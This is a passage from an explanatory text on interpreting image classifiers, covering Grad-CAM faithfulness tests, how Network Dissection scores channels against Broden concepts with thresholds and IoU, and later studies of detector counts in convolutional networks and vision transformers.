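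The outcome can also depend on how the test removes part of an image. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared several methods on breast MRI scans and found that the ranking changed substantially with the values that replaced the removed pixels. The methods separated more clearly when the test left the pixels unchanged and instead hid parts of the image from the network's attention mechanism. Grad-CAM was among the strongest methods that explain a particular class, but it scored about the same as Gradient Attention Rollout, even though their maps looked noticeably different on scans without a lesion.

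Grad-CAM's faithfulness also depends on the network. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer of 90 versions of three networks, with accuracies from 10% to 80%. One measure of faithfulness showed no consistent trend with accuracy. Overall, the explanations were more faithful for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt than for VGG16, which the study attributes to the greater complexity of the first two. The analysis by Draelos and Carin suggests another possible reason, at least for ResNet50, which ends in global average pooling. This makes Grad-CAM exact at its last convolutional layer, whereas VGG16's three fully connected layers can introduce the averaging error. The comparison can't settle which explanation is right because the networks differ in many other ways.

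A cleaner approach is to build images so that we know in advance what the network will rely on. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) pastes coloured circles, squares and triangles onto crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background is unrelated to the class, so any highlight on it is an error. For natural photographs, nobody knows the correct map, because the network may have learned a shortcut that no person would think of.

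The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) tests Grad-CAM on a network deliberately trained with a shortcut, a marker in the top-left corner of images that gave away the class. The network classified 98% of marked test images correctly but only 63% of clean ones. On marked images, the strongest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the 5×5-pixel marker 100% of the time, so the map exposed the shortcut. On clean images, it still fell in that area 92% of the time. The textbook takes this as a sign that the network still relies on that corner, which is plausible, since the absence of a marker may itself have been informative. But someone who saw only the map for a clean image would see an empty corner highlighted, with nothing to indicate what pattern the network detects there.

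## How Network Dissection scores a channel against a concept

Network Dissection gives channels concept labels, which a class activation map does not provide. It compares the regions where a channel activates with existing outlines of concepts, such as "tree", in a large set of photographs, and labels the channel with the concept it matches best. The method runs the photographs through the network once and records the activation maps, without any training or gradients.

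### Broden, the labelled images

The method needs images with many kinds of label, from colours to whole scenes. No existing collection had every kind, so Bau and colleagues merged five into the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset (Broden). *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of methods that relate networks to concepts, gives its size as 63,305 images. The labels fall into six categories.

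| Category | Average images per concept | Concepts | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 59,250 | 11 | Software |
| Material | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Part | 854 | 234 | ADE and Pascal-Part |
| Object | 491 | 584 | ADE and Pascal-Context |
| Texture | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Scene | 38 | 468 | ADE |

Labels for objects, parts and materials apply to specific pixels, while scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A program labelled every pixel with one of eleven common colour names.

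To merge the collections, Bau and colleagues combined synonyms so that each concept corresponds to one English word, ignored position words such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". One pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel labeled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. Broden includes only labels with at least ten images.

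The concept counts in the table add up to 1,376, but the 2017 paper describes 1,197 segmentation tasks. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the paper, prints the same table and gives the total as 1,197. A follow-up study, *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018), helps locate the gap. It dropped 8 scene concepts that had no validation images, which left 1,189, and reported that 682 of these have pixel annotations. Those 682 are the objects, parts, materials and colours, for which the table lists 861 entries. The difference is 179, the same as the gap between 1,376 and 1,197. The likely reason is that some words occur in more than one category, as "door" could name an object in a room and a part of a car. Broden would then have 1,197 distinct words and 1,376 pairs of word and category.

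Many of these concepts are rare. *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019) kept only the concepts with at least 1,000 examples, about 200 of the 1,189. *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018) introduced Broden+, a cleaned-up version of Broden with 57,095 images. Broden+ includes an object class only if it appears in at least 50 images and covers at least 50,000 pixels.

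The labels can also be wrong. *Hide and Seek* (2026) used a repackaged version of Broden made up of cropped images. After inconsistent early results, the researchers looked for concepts that their image encoder struggled to recognise and inspected the worst of them by hand. They found that the labels were at fault, removed 27 concepts and kept 143. The cropping may have introduced some of these errors, so the result doesn't mean that a sixth of the original concepts are mislabelled. It is still a reason for caution, since *CE-FAM* (2025) describes Broden as widely used in research on concept-based explanation.

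### From activations to a mask

The first step is to run every Broden image through the network and record the activation map A_k(x) of each channel k on each image x. (In this section x stands for a whole image, not a horizontal position.)

An activation map contains numbers, while an annotation mask only marks each pixel as inside or outside the concept. Comparing them requires a cut-off above which a node counts as highly active. Bau and colleagues set this threshold T_k separately for each channel so that

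$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

where a_k is the value of a node in channel k, taken over all positions in all images. The threshold is therefore the value that only the top 0.5% of the channel's nodes exceed. In conv5_3 of VGG-16, where each channel has 196 nodes per image, this comes to about one highly active node per image on average. Over the whole of Broden it is about 62,000 nodes out of 12.4 million.

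Fixing the share of positions above the threshold, rather than the threshold itself, makes channels comparable. One channel may routinely reach values of 100 while another never goes above 2, so a common threshold of 10 would make the first fire often and the second never. But fixing the share also means that every channel fires on 0.5% of positions, whether or not it detects anything in particular. If a channel responds strongly only to something very rare, its threshold falls until weaker responses to other things make up the rest of the 0.5%.

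*Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (2021) points out that finding this threshold requires holding the activations for the whole data set in memory, which is infeasible for large models and large data sets.

Next, the method enlarges the activation map to the size of the annotation mask by bilinear interpolation. Bau and colleagues place each node of the map at the centre of its receptive field, where the pixels have the most influence on it. Each pixel between nodes then gets a weighted average of the surrounding nodes' values, with nearer nodes counting for more. If two neighbouring nodes in a row have the values 8 and 4, a pixel a quarter of the way from the first to the second gets 7, and a pixel halfway gets 6.

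Calling the enlarged map S_k(x), the last step in making the mask is to apply the threshold:

$$M_k(x) = \big[\, S_k(x) \geq T_k \,\big]$$

The mask M_k(x) marks every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T_k. This mask is unrelated to the class activation map M_c. If T_k is 6 in the example, the mask ends halfway between the two nodes.

Exact scores depend a little on the software, because several details of this step vary between implementations. Zhou and colleagues note in the extended paper that a channel may respond to something off the centre of its receptive field, which shifts the mask by a few pixels. Fong and Vedaldi did not place activations at receptive-field centres, to save time, and they applied the threshold before enlarging the map. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, the faster code that the MIT group released in 2018, uses a different function to enlarge the map, and its results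 differ slightly from the original, according to its documentation.

The mask covers only roughly 0.5% of the pixels because the threshold T_k is chosen before interpolation, so that 0.5% of nodes exceed it. A single node just above T_k with inactive neighbours marks only a few pixels, because the interpolated values drop below T_k a short distance from the node. A node at twice the threshold marks a much larger patch.

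### Measuring the overlap

Bau and colleagues compare the mask with the annotation mask L_c(x) of concept c by intersection over union (IoU), summed over images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The bars denote the number of pixels. The formula sums over all images before dividing, so the result is one ratio for the whole data set, not an average of the ratios for single images. An invented example with three images and the concept "tree" shows the calculation.

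| | Pixels where the channel fires | Tree pixels | Overlap | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 800 | 5,200 |
| Image 2 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Image 3 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Total | 1,500 | 7,000 | 800 | 7,700 |

The score is 800 / 7,700, or 0.104. Averaging the three separate ratios would give 0.051. Image 2 lowers the score because the channel fires where there is no tree, and image 3 lowers it because the channel misses a tree.

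Image 2 should count only if it has object labels. If it came from the texture collection, a tree in its background would be unlabeled, and the channel's firing there might be correct. Bau and colleagues therefore sum only over images that have at least one label of the same category as c, which means object labels for "tree" and texture labels for "striped". Without image 2, the score in the example would be 800 / 7,200, or 0.111.

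Fong and Vedaldi's *Net2Vec* narrows the sum further, to images that contain the concept. This excludes image 2 even if it is a fully annotated street scene without a tree. A channel that fires on both trees and parked cars loses much less of its score under this rule, so scores from *Net2Vec* and Network Dissection are not comparable, even though both are called IoU.

*Verification of Size Invariance* notes that a score summed over a set of images penalises errors on small objects more than on large ones, and that coarse activation maps make the problem worse. In conv5_3, one node corresponds to 256 pixels, so a 100-pixel object that lies entirely inside a one-node mask has an IoU of only 0.39, even though the channel fired in the right place.

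### From scores to labels and counts

Each channel now has a score for every concept. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If a channel passes this cut-off for several concepts, they label it with only the highest-scoring one.

Zhou and colleagues summarise a layer by counting its unique detectors, the distinct concepts among its channels' labels. Six channels labelled "lamp" count as six detectors but only one unique detector. They used this count to measure a network's interpretability because it captures the variety of concepts, though they acknowledge that it may favour larger networks, which have more channels that could match a concept.

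Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) also released their code. The result files list each channel's best concept in every category, so a user can see that a channel labelled "grass" also scored well on "green". However, a sample script counts unique detectors differently from the paper. It adds up the channels that score above 0.04 in each category and stores the sum as the overall number of unique detectors, so the six lamp channels would add six, and a channel that passes in two categories would count twice. Anyone who compares a new network with the published counts should check which rule produced the number.

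### Why good scores look low

On their project page, Bau and colleagues show 30 channels from three networks as examples of clear matches, with IoU scores from 0.058 to 0.293. These scores would be poor in the ImageNet localization task, where the standard is 0.5, but here they are low mostly because of the activation threshold.

Suppose a channel's mask covers a share t of all pixels and the concept covers a share p. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two shares, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger. Therefore

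$$\mathrm{IoU} \leq \frac{\min(t,p)}{\max(t,p)}$$

With t = 0.005 and a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, the highest possible score is 0.005 / 0.05, or 0.10. The channel reaches this score only if every pixel on which it fires belongs to the concept. Even then, it marks only a tenth of the concept's area, because the threshold limits it to 0.5% of all pixels.

The following table gives this ceiling for concepts of different sizes, under the 2017 threshold and the looser 1% threshold that Bau and colleagues adopted in 2020. The last column shows how much of the channel's firing must fall on the concept to reach the cut-off of 0.04 under the 2017 threshold.

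| Share of pixels in the concept | Ceiling, t = 0.5% | Ceiling, t = 1% | Firing needed on the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 81% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 100% |

Under the 2017 rules, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels cannot have a detector, however well a channel matches it. This affects colours in particular. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9.1% of the pixels, and a channel can score at most 0.055 against it.

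*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a critique of claims that networks represent human concepts, objects that the cut-off of 0.04 is surprisingly low and unexplained, and that even the best matches overlap by only about 30%. The ceiling on IoU partly answers these objections. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, an IoU of 0.30 is impossible, and a channel that fired at random positions would score about 0.005, so a score of 0.04 is well above chance.

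The rest of the objection stands, because the same cut-off is a very different test for different concepts, as the last column of the table shows. For a concept that covers 10% of the pixels, a channel must place four fifths of its firing on the concept to pass. For one that covers 0.1%, a channel can pass with 95% of its firing elsewhere, and a reader who sees only the label can't tell. Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off by reporting that other values change the number of detectors in all networks but leave the ranking of the networks stable. That supports using the cut-off to compare networks, but not the claim that any particular channel above 0.04 detects its concept.

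Very rare concepts also have a low maximum score, because they cover far fewer pixels than a channel fires on. Object labels come from the 32,313 ADE and Pascal images in Broden+. An object that appears in only ten of them and fills a tenth of each covers about 0.003% of the pixels, so a channel that fires on 0.5% of them cannot score above about 0.006. No channel can realistically receive that object as a label, even though it is on the list.

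All these figures assume that the channel fires on 0.5% of the pixels it is scored on. But Bau and colleagues set the threshold over all of Broden and compute the score only on images with labels of the right category, where the share can be quite different. For example, texture images make up about a tenth of Broden+. If all of a channel's strong activations fell on them, it would fire on about 5% of their area, and the ceiling for a texture that covers 2% of that area would be 0.4. If the channel fired mostly on scenes and on only 0.1% of the texture images' area, the ceiling for the same texture would be 0.05. The ceiling therefore varies by channel as well as by concept, and scores for "striped" and "tree" are not on quite the same scale.

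The same arithmetic helps to explain why the choice of threshold affects the labels. Zhou and colleagues varied the share from 0.25% to 4%. They found fewer objects below 0.5%, and above it more channels received general labels, such as colours and textures. For example, with a loose threshold, the colour brown was the best match for both a channel that responds to paintings and one that responds to horses. They conclude that a tight threshold reveals the specific concept a channel responds to, which is reasonable, since the strongest activations are the most selective. But the score also favours concepts whose size is close to that of the mask. If brown covers 10% of the pixels and paintings cover 0.5%, the highest possible scores at a share of 0.5% are 0.05 for brown and 1.00 for paintings. At a share of 4%, they are 0.40 and 0.125. Some of the change from "painting" to "brown" would therefore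 occur even if the channel were equally selective at every level of activation.

### The 2020 version

In 2020, Bau and colleagues raised the share of firing positions from 0.5% to 1%, which doubles the highest possible score for any concept that covers more than 1% of the pixels. They also computed the threshold on the enlarged maps, so the mask covers 1% of the pixels by construction.

The larger change was that Bau and colleagues replaced the hand-drawn outlines with the output of another neural network, the segmentation model from *Unified Perceptual Parsing*, which marks the objects, parts and materials in any photograph. They added colours by rule, from each pixel's red, green and blue values. Because the images no longer needed annotations, they could score the channels of a scene classifier on held-out images from its own data set. They could also dissect a network that generates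 pictures, for which no hand-drawn outlines exist. Every image now also has labels of every category, so the threshold and the score apply to the same pixels.

The segmentation model's labels are less reliable than human annotations. The model's mean IoU against them was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A channel that matched the real airplanes perfectly would score lower if the model missed some of them. A channel can also score too high if it and the model make the same mistake, such as counting the runway as part of the airplane.

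The concept list changed as well. Each channel is scored against 1,825 concepts according to the main text, though the methods section lists 1,823 (335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours). To find channels that respond to only one section of an object, Bau and colleagues created 1,340 of the parts by counting the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box around each object class as separate concepts. Scenes and textures are no longer on the list, so a channel that would have been labelled "striped" in 2017 must now match something else or go without a label. For all these reasons, detector counts from 2017 and 2020 are not comparable.

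Channel 150 of the scene-trained VGG-16, the airplane detector mentioned earlier, scored an IoU of 9.0% under the new rules. Bau and colleagues also tested it without using outlines. They took ImageNet photographs that the network had never seen and used the channel's highest activation in each one to decide whether it showed an airplane. The balanced accuracy was 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. So a channel with an IoU of 9% can still be quite useful for finding its concept.

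### What human raters thought of the labels

The IoU measures how closely a channel's activations match a concept's outlines, so a label can score well even if a person would choose a different description. In 2017 the MIT group therefore compared the method's labels with human labels on all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes.

Zhou and colleagues used only the channels whose 2014 descriptions new raters had confirmed. They asked raters whether each label, human or automatic, described most of a channel's 15 patches. The two kinds of label came in random order, and the raters didn't know which were which.

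| Layer | Channels with a confirmed description | Human label judged descriptive | Network Dissection label judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Network Dissection did worse than people at every layer. The gap was widest at conv1 (45 points) and narrowest at conv2 and conv5 (20 points). Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to the concept list, since Broden's colours and textures describe only a minority of the channels there well. Early filters often respond to features such as an edge at a certain angle, which none of Broden's six categories is designed to cover.

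The extended paper breaks the results down by type of concept. At conv5, raters accepted 75% of the method's labels for object channels, 86% for scene channels and only 39% for texture channels. For human-written labels, the rates were 90%, 81% and 96%. The method did slightly better than people on scenes, but there were only 21 scene channels. It did worst on the 23 texture channels.

Network Dissection isn't always wrong when it disagrees with the human label. For one channel in the fourth layer, people wrote "horizontal lines" and Network Dissection gave "crosswalk". For another, people wrote "windows" and the method gave "chequered". A crosswalk is a set of parallel lines and a wall of windows is chequered, so the top-ranked images for each channel may fit both labels.

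The 71% overstates the method's overall performance for two reasons. The test covers only the channels that people could describe, so the accepted labels at conv5 cover about 138 of 256 channels, or 54%. The raters also saw only the strongest patches, so the test cannot detect overly broad labels, the same flaw that Oikarinen and colleagues identified in the 2014 study.

### Channels whose concept is not on the list

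Network Dissection can only match a channel to concepts labeled in Broden. Bau and colleagues note that a channel scores poorly and counts as uninterpretable if it matches a concept that people would understand but Broden lacks. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example. A person could easily understand a channel that fired only on room corners by glancing at its top images. However, Broden has outlines for walls, ceilings and floors but not for corners, so the channel's firing would be split among three large concepts, and its score for each would probably be below 0.04.

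The list may also contain only a more general concept than the one a channel detects. Zhou and colleagues mention a channel that detects the leg of a wooden stool. Its closest match in Broden might be "chair", but the IoU would be low because a leg is a small part of a chair. The ceiling lowers the score further for common objects. A channel may also get a respectable score for the wrong concept if it detects something missing from the list that nearly always occurs with a listed concept. For example, a channel that detects a horse's bridle may be labeled "horse".

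A channel may therefore lack a label for at least three reasons. It may respond to a mixture that no short description fits, it may detect a clear concept that is missing from the list, or its concept may be on the list but too large or too rare to reach the cut-off. All of these affect the number of detectors counted in a layer, so comparing two networks by that number is fair only if the list suits both equally well. That is doubtful when one network was trained on scenes and the other on dog breeds, because Broden has only the label "dog" for what may be many different detectors.

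The remedy is to supply other concepts, which is possible because the procedure needs only images and masks. *Verification of Size Invariance*, for example, made masks for body parts such as "head" from the marked skeletons of people in photographs. *Concept Embedding Analysis* lists traffic-sign images with labels for colours, shapes and parts.

Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2020), in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, dissected three networks that outline tumours in MRI scans. Broden isn't suited to these images, so they took their concepts from the outlines supplied with the scans, such as the whole tumour and its core. They reported individual channels that matched the whole tumour region, and others that seemed to detect the oedema (swelling) around the tumour or the brain's white and grey matter.

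These results are less firm than the original method would suggest, because Natekar and colleagues changed the procedure in several ways. They chose a threshold of 1% because it gave the best results, both by eye and in agreement with the known outlines. They also cleaned up each mask before scoring it, removing scattered specks and keeping only the largest connected region inside the brain. If a channel fired on the tumour and on several other places, this step would remove the other places and raise the channel's score, so the IoU reflects the clean-up as well as the channel.

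For concepts without outlines, including white and grey matter, the researchers identified the channels by looking at the masks, much as the crowd workers did in 2014. The white and grey matter channels are the most interesting finding because nothing in the training labels marked either tissue. A channel that matches the whole tumour is less surprising, since it is close to what the networks were trained to produce. The white and grey matter channels have no score, and scoring against the list of outlined concepts could not have found them.

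## Which networks contain channels that match concepts

Before comparing networks, Bau and colleagues tested whether labelling single channels makes sense. A layer with 256 channels describes each position in an image by 256 numbers, which define a point in a space with one axis per channel. A concept such as "tree" may correspond to a direction in this space, but not necessarily one that lies along an axis.

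Bau and colleagues considered two hypotheses. The first is that most directions match some concept, so a single channel is no more likely to match one than a random combination of channels. The second is that directions matching a concept are rare, and training aligns them with the channels. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that they saw no difference between single units and random combinations, and Bau and colleagues took the first hypothesis as the default.

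### The rotation experiment

The experiment replaced the channels with random mixtures of themselves and counted the unique detectors again. It used the last convolutional layer (conv5) of an AlexNet trained on scenes. If f(x) stands for the 256 values at one position, the new values are

$$r(x) = Q\,f(x)$$

where Q is a random orthogonal matrix of 256 × 256 numbers. Such a matrix rotates the whole space without changing any length or angle, so the layer holds the same information along different axes.

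Suppose channel a has the value 10 on trees and 0 on lamps, and channel b has 0 on trees and 10 on lamps. A rotation by 45 degrees gives the new channels (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The sum is 7.1 on both trees and lamps, so it no longer separates them. The difference is 7.1 on trees and −7.1 on lamps, so it still detects trees. With 256 channels, each original channel contributes little to a new one, because the squared weights in each row of the rotation matrix Q add up to 1 and a typical weight is therefore about 1/16. A tree channel with the value 10 adds only about 0.6 to a new channel that also contains the other 255.

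The rotation doesn't affect the network's predictions as long as the next layer first undoes it. If g is the rest of the network, the new version is

$$g'(r) = g(Q^{T} r)$$

Because QᵀQ is the identity matrix, g′ receives the same values that g received before, so every image gets the same scores. In the example, adding the two new channels and dividing by √2 gives back a.

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, using fractional powers of Q that follow a straight path from no rotation to the full one. The number of unique detectors fell as the rotation increased. Both results contradict the first hypothesis and agree with the second.

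The extended paper by Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on scenes and on objects. The number of detectors dropped in both, and it dropped more in the scene network, which started with more. To check that later layers can learn from a rotated layer without the rotation being undone, Zhou and colleagues froze the scene network up to pool5 and retrained the fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy went from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original channels and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. So a network can classify about equally well whether or not its channels match concepts.

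The experiment shows that channels match concepts better than random directions do, which is enough to justify examining them one by one. A carefully chosen mixture of channels might still match a concept better than any single channel does. Concepts and channels also need not pair up one to one, since several channels can share a label, and a concept can be spread over many channels that each match it poorly.

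The rotated layer still had about a fifth as many unique detectors as the original. Some arbitrary directions will therefore match a concept, so an IoU just above 0.04 is weak evidence that training gave a channel a particular role.

Zhou and colleagues compared the best single channel for each of five concepts with the best rotated one. For most concepts, the single channel had a higher IoU and more consistent top images. For "head", the rotated channel's top images also looked consistent, but its IoU over the whole data set was lower. This may be why the 2013 study saw no difference, if it judged directions by their strongest images.

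### Early and late layers

This part and the next two compare networks designed between 2012 and 2017. The 2014 study had already found more object detectors in later layers. The table below gives the numbers for the scene-trained AlexNet. It sorts the channels for which raters confirmed a human description, so it doesn't depend on which concepts are in Broden.

| Type of description | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
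|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Confirmed channels | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |

Colours make up 63% of the confirmed channels in conv1 and 6% in conv5, while objects rise from 4% to 59%. In Network Dissection's own labels, colours and textures also dominate the first two layers, and objects and parts are more common in conv5. Zhou and colleagues found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 as well. They suggest this is because layers build on each other, which lets deeper ones represent more complex things.

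Object and part detectors began to appear in conv5 after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training images. Bau and colleagues found no sign that, during training, conv5 channels as a group follow the order seen across layers, first detecting textures and later objects. Individual channels did change what they detected. Zhou and colleagues describe one that detected roads before cars, and another that went from roads to airplanes.

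### Architecture and width

Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of five architectures. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. ResNet and DenseNet are very deep networks with shortcuts that carry a layer's output past later layers. The researchers concluded that deeper architectures seem to allow more interpretable channels.

These networks differ in width as well as depth. ResNet-152 has 2,048 channels in its last layer, VGG-16 has 512 and AlexNet has 256. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of channels, VGG came first. Which network is most interpretable therefore depends on whether one wants many concepts or a high chance that a given channel detects a distinct one.

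To study width directly, Network Dissection tripled AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 channels and replaced the fully connected layers with global average pooling, the design that CAM needs. Scene accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, but conv5 had many more detectors and more unique detectors. The comparison can't separate the effect of the extra channels from that of the pooling, which also changes how each channel is trained. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and 2,048 channels, added few new concepts. The paper suggests that AlexNet may have reached the limit of what it can separate, or that classifying scenes doesn't require more concepts. The limited number of labels in Broden could also have contributed.

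### Training data and training methods

For the architectures tested, networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on objects. Bau and colleagues attribute this to the fact that scenes contain many objects, so detectors for those objects are useful to the network. Part of the gap may also be because Broden's list of concepts suits scenes better.

When a network moves to a new task, many channels keep their concept. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on objects and continued its training on scenes. Of the 256 conv5 channels, 139 kept the same concept. Among the other 117, the old and new concepts often looked alike:

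- 47 had similar shapes
- 31 had similar textures
- 18 had similar colours
- 13 were similar types of object
- 8 had no clear similarity

One channel switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and another from dogs to horses. In the opposite direction, from scenes to objects, 135 channels kept their concept.

Self-supervised networks train on tasks that need no human labels, such as putting the pieces of a picture in order. Zhou and colleagues dissected 12 of them and found many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The detectors varied with the training task. A network trained to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect, since it never received colour as input. Networks trained to match pictures to sounds or to put picture pieces in order had some detectors for objects and parts. By contrast, a network trained to write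 captions had many object detectors, which fits the idea that ordinary descriptions contain information about objects.

Bau and colleagues also varied the training of the scene AlexNet while keeping its architecture and data the same.

| Version | Accuracy | Effect on conv5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three new random starts | about 50.0% | Similar number of detectors |
| Without dropout | 49.2% | More texture detectors, fewer object detectors |
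| With batch normalization | 50.5% | Clearly fewer detectors |

Batch normalization rescales each layer's values to a standard range, which speeds up training. Bau and colleagues offer only an intuition for its effect on detectors, which is that the rescaling makes it easy for a network to rotate its axes while it learns, with the same result as the random rotation. ResNet and DenseNet both use batch normalization and still had the most unique detectors, so either its effect in AlexNet doesn't carry over to every design or other differences outweigh it.

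Zhou and colleagues tested how useful many networks were for other tasks by training simple classifiers on their last-layer activations, using new data sets. Accuracy tended to be higher for networks with more unique object detectors, but the correlation was loose. The supervised and self-supervised networks form separate clusters in their plots, so much of the correlation may come from the gap between the two groups. On a test of recognizing human actions, the best features came from a ResNet-152 trained on objects, although the same architecture trained on scenes had more object detectors.

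### Counts in a classifier and a generator

In 2020, Bau and colleagues applied the revised method, with its automatic outlines and larger concept list, to a VGG-16 trained on scenes. The 512 channels of conv5_3 matched 93 concepts: 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Some concepts, such as "airplane" and "head", had more than one channel. Two layers earlier, conv5_1 matched only 28 object classes but 25 parts, the most of any layer, along with 9 materials and 8 colours.

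Bau and colleagues also dissected a generator, a network that turns 512 random numbers into a picture of a kitchen through 15 convolutional layers. It learned from unlabeled kitchen photographs. In a generator, the activations come before the picture, so the researchers compared each channel's active region with the objects that appeared in the output.

The number of concepts peaked in the middle of the generator, at a layer with 512 channels on a 16×16 grid. For this layer they report 19 channels for objects, 41 for parts, one for a material and six for colours. Parts outnumber whole objects here, the reverse of the classifier's last layer. The difference in position makes sense, because a generator works in the opposite direction to a classifier, and its last layers produce pixels. (The classifier's figures count concepts and the generator's text speaks of units, so the exact numbers may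 not be comparable.)

The generator is good evidence that object channels don't depend on scene labels. But a channel that matches a concept isn't necessarily the only source of it. One channel that matched parts of windows predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, yet the generator also produced many pictures with large windows without that channel firing.

### Larger and newer networks

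After 2017, image networks grew much larger and trained on far more data. This could make individual channels easier to interpret, because in a network with more channels, each channel can serve fewer purposes. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

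In the test, participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images activated it more. About 30 people judged each of 767 randomly chosen units. Guessing would give 50%, and a high score means people could work out what the unit responds to. The test used no concept list, so a unit could score high whether or not its concept has a name.

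When shown photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks scored better than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored slightly worse. Accuracy on ImageNet, which ranged from about 60% to 85%, was unrelated to the scores for photographs.

The 80% applies only to images at the extremes. In a harder version, Zimmermann and colleagues took the strongly activating image from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, and scores fell sharply for both networks tested this way. Participants had evidently learned what the unit's strongest images have in common, and this didn't help them much with even slightly weaker ones.

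Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this kind of test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit, so people should have scored 50%. Instead, people scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. In 2023, people had scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Measured from the new baselines, the transformer ranks higher, with a gain of more than 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

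This undermines rankings based on small differences between networks, including the claim that the newest ones are slightly worse. The 2023 result still isn't evidence that scale helps, because the correction covers only two of the nine networks and changes their scores by a few points.

### Vision transformers

Many recent image networks are vision transformers. ViT-B/16, a common one, cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches and represents each patch as a list of 768 numbers, which it updates through 12 blocks of layers. Every block includes an operation called attention, which updates each patch's list using information from all the other patches. Each position in the list has one value per patch, so it can serve as a channel, although studies of transformers usually call it a neuron.

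Network Dissection doesn't support transformers directly. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) works around this by placing each patch's value at the patch's position in the image, which gives a 14×14 map like those of VGG-16. This assumes that a patch's value mostly reflects what is in that patch, which is less certain in a transformer than in a convolutional network because attention can bring in information from anywhere in the image, starting in the first block.

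In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled channels without masks, using CLIP-Dissect. This method finds the images that activate a channel most. It then uses a separate model, trained to match images with text, to pick the word from a list of 20,000 that best fits those images relative to images in general. They labelled four vision transformers with the same architecture but different training, plus a ResNet-50 for comparison.

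Colours were the main category in the first block of all four transformers and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle blocks, and objects, animals and plants in the late ones. The number of different concepts per block started below 100 and roughly doubled. In the first block of one transformer, 19 channels had the label "green", whereas in late blocks most labels occurred only once or twice. Because the transformers and ResNet-50 showed a similar progression, the order found in 2017 is not just a consequence of small receptive fields in early layers.

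The results also qualify the 2017 finding about self-supervised networks. DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million unlabelled images, had a very high share of channels for animals and plants in its late blocks and a steep rise in object channels in its last block. Its channel labels also fitted better on average than those of the other three networks. Another self-supervised transformer, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images, still had almost half of its labelled channels in the middle blocks matching textures and materials. The training task seems to matter more than the absence of training labels.

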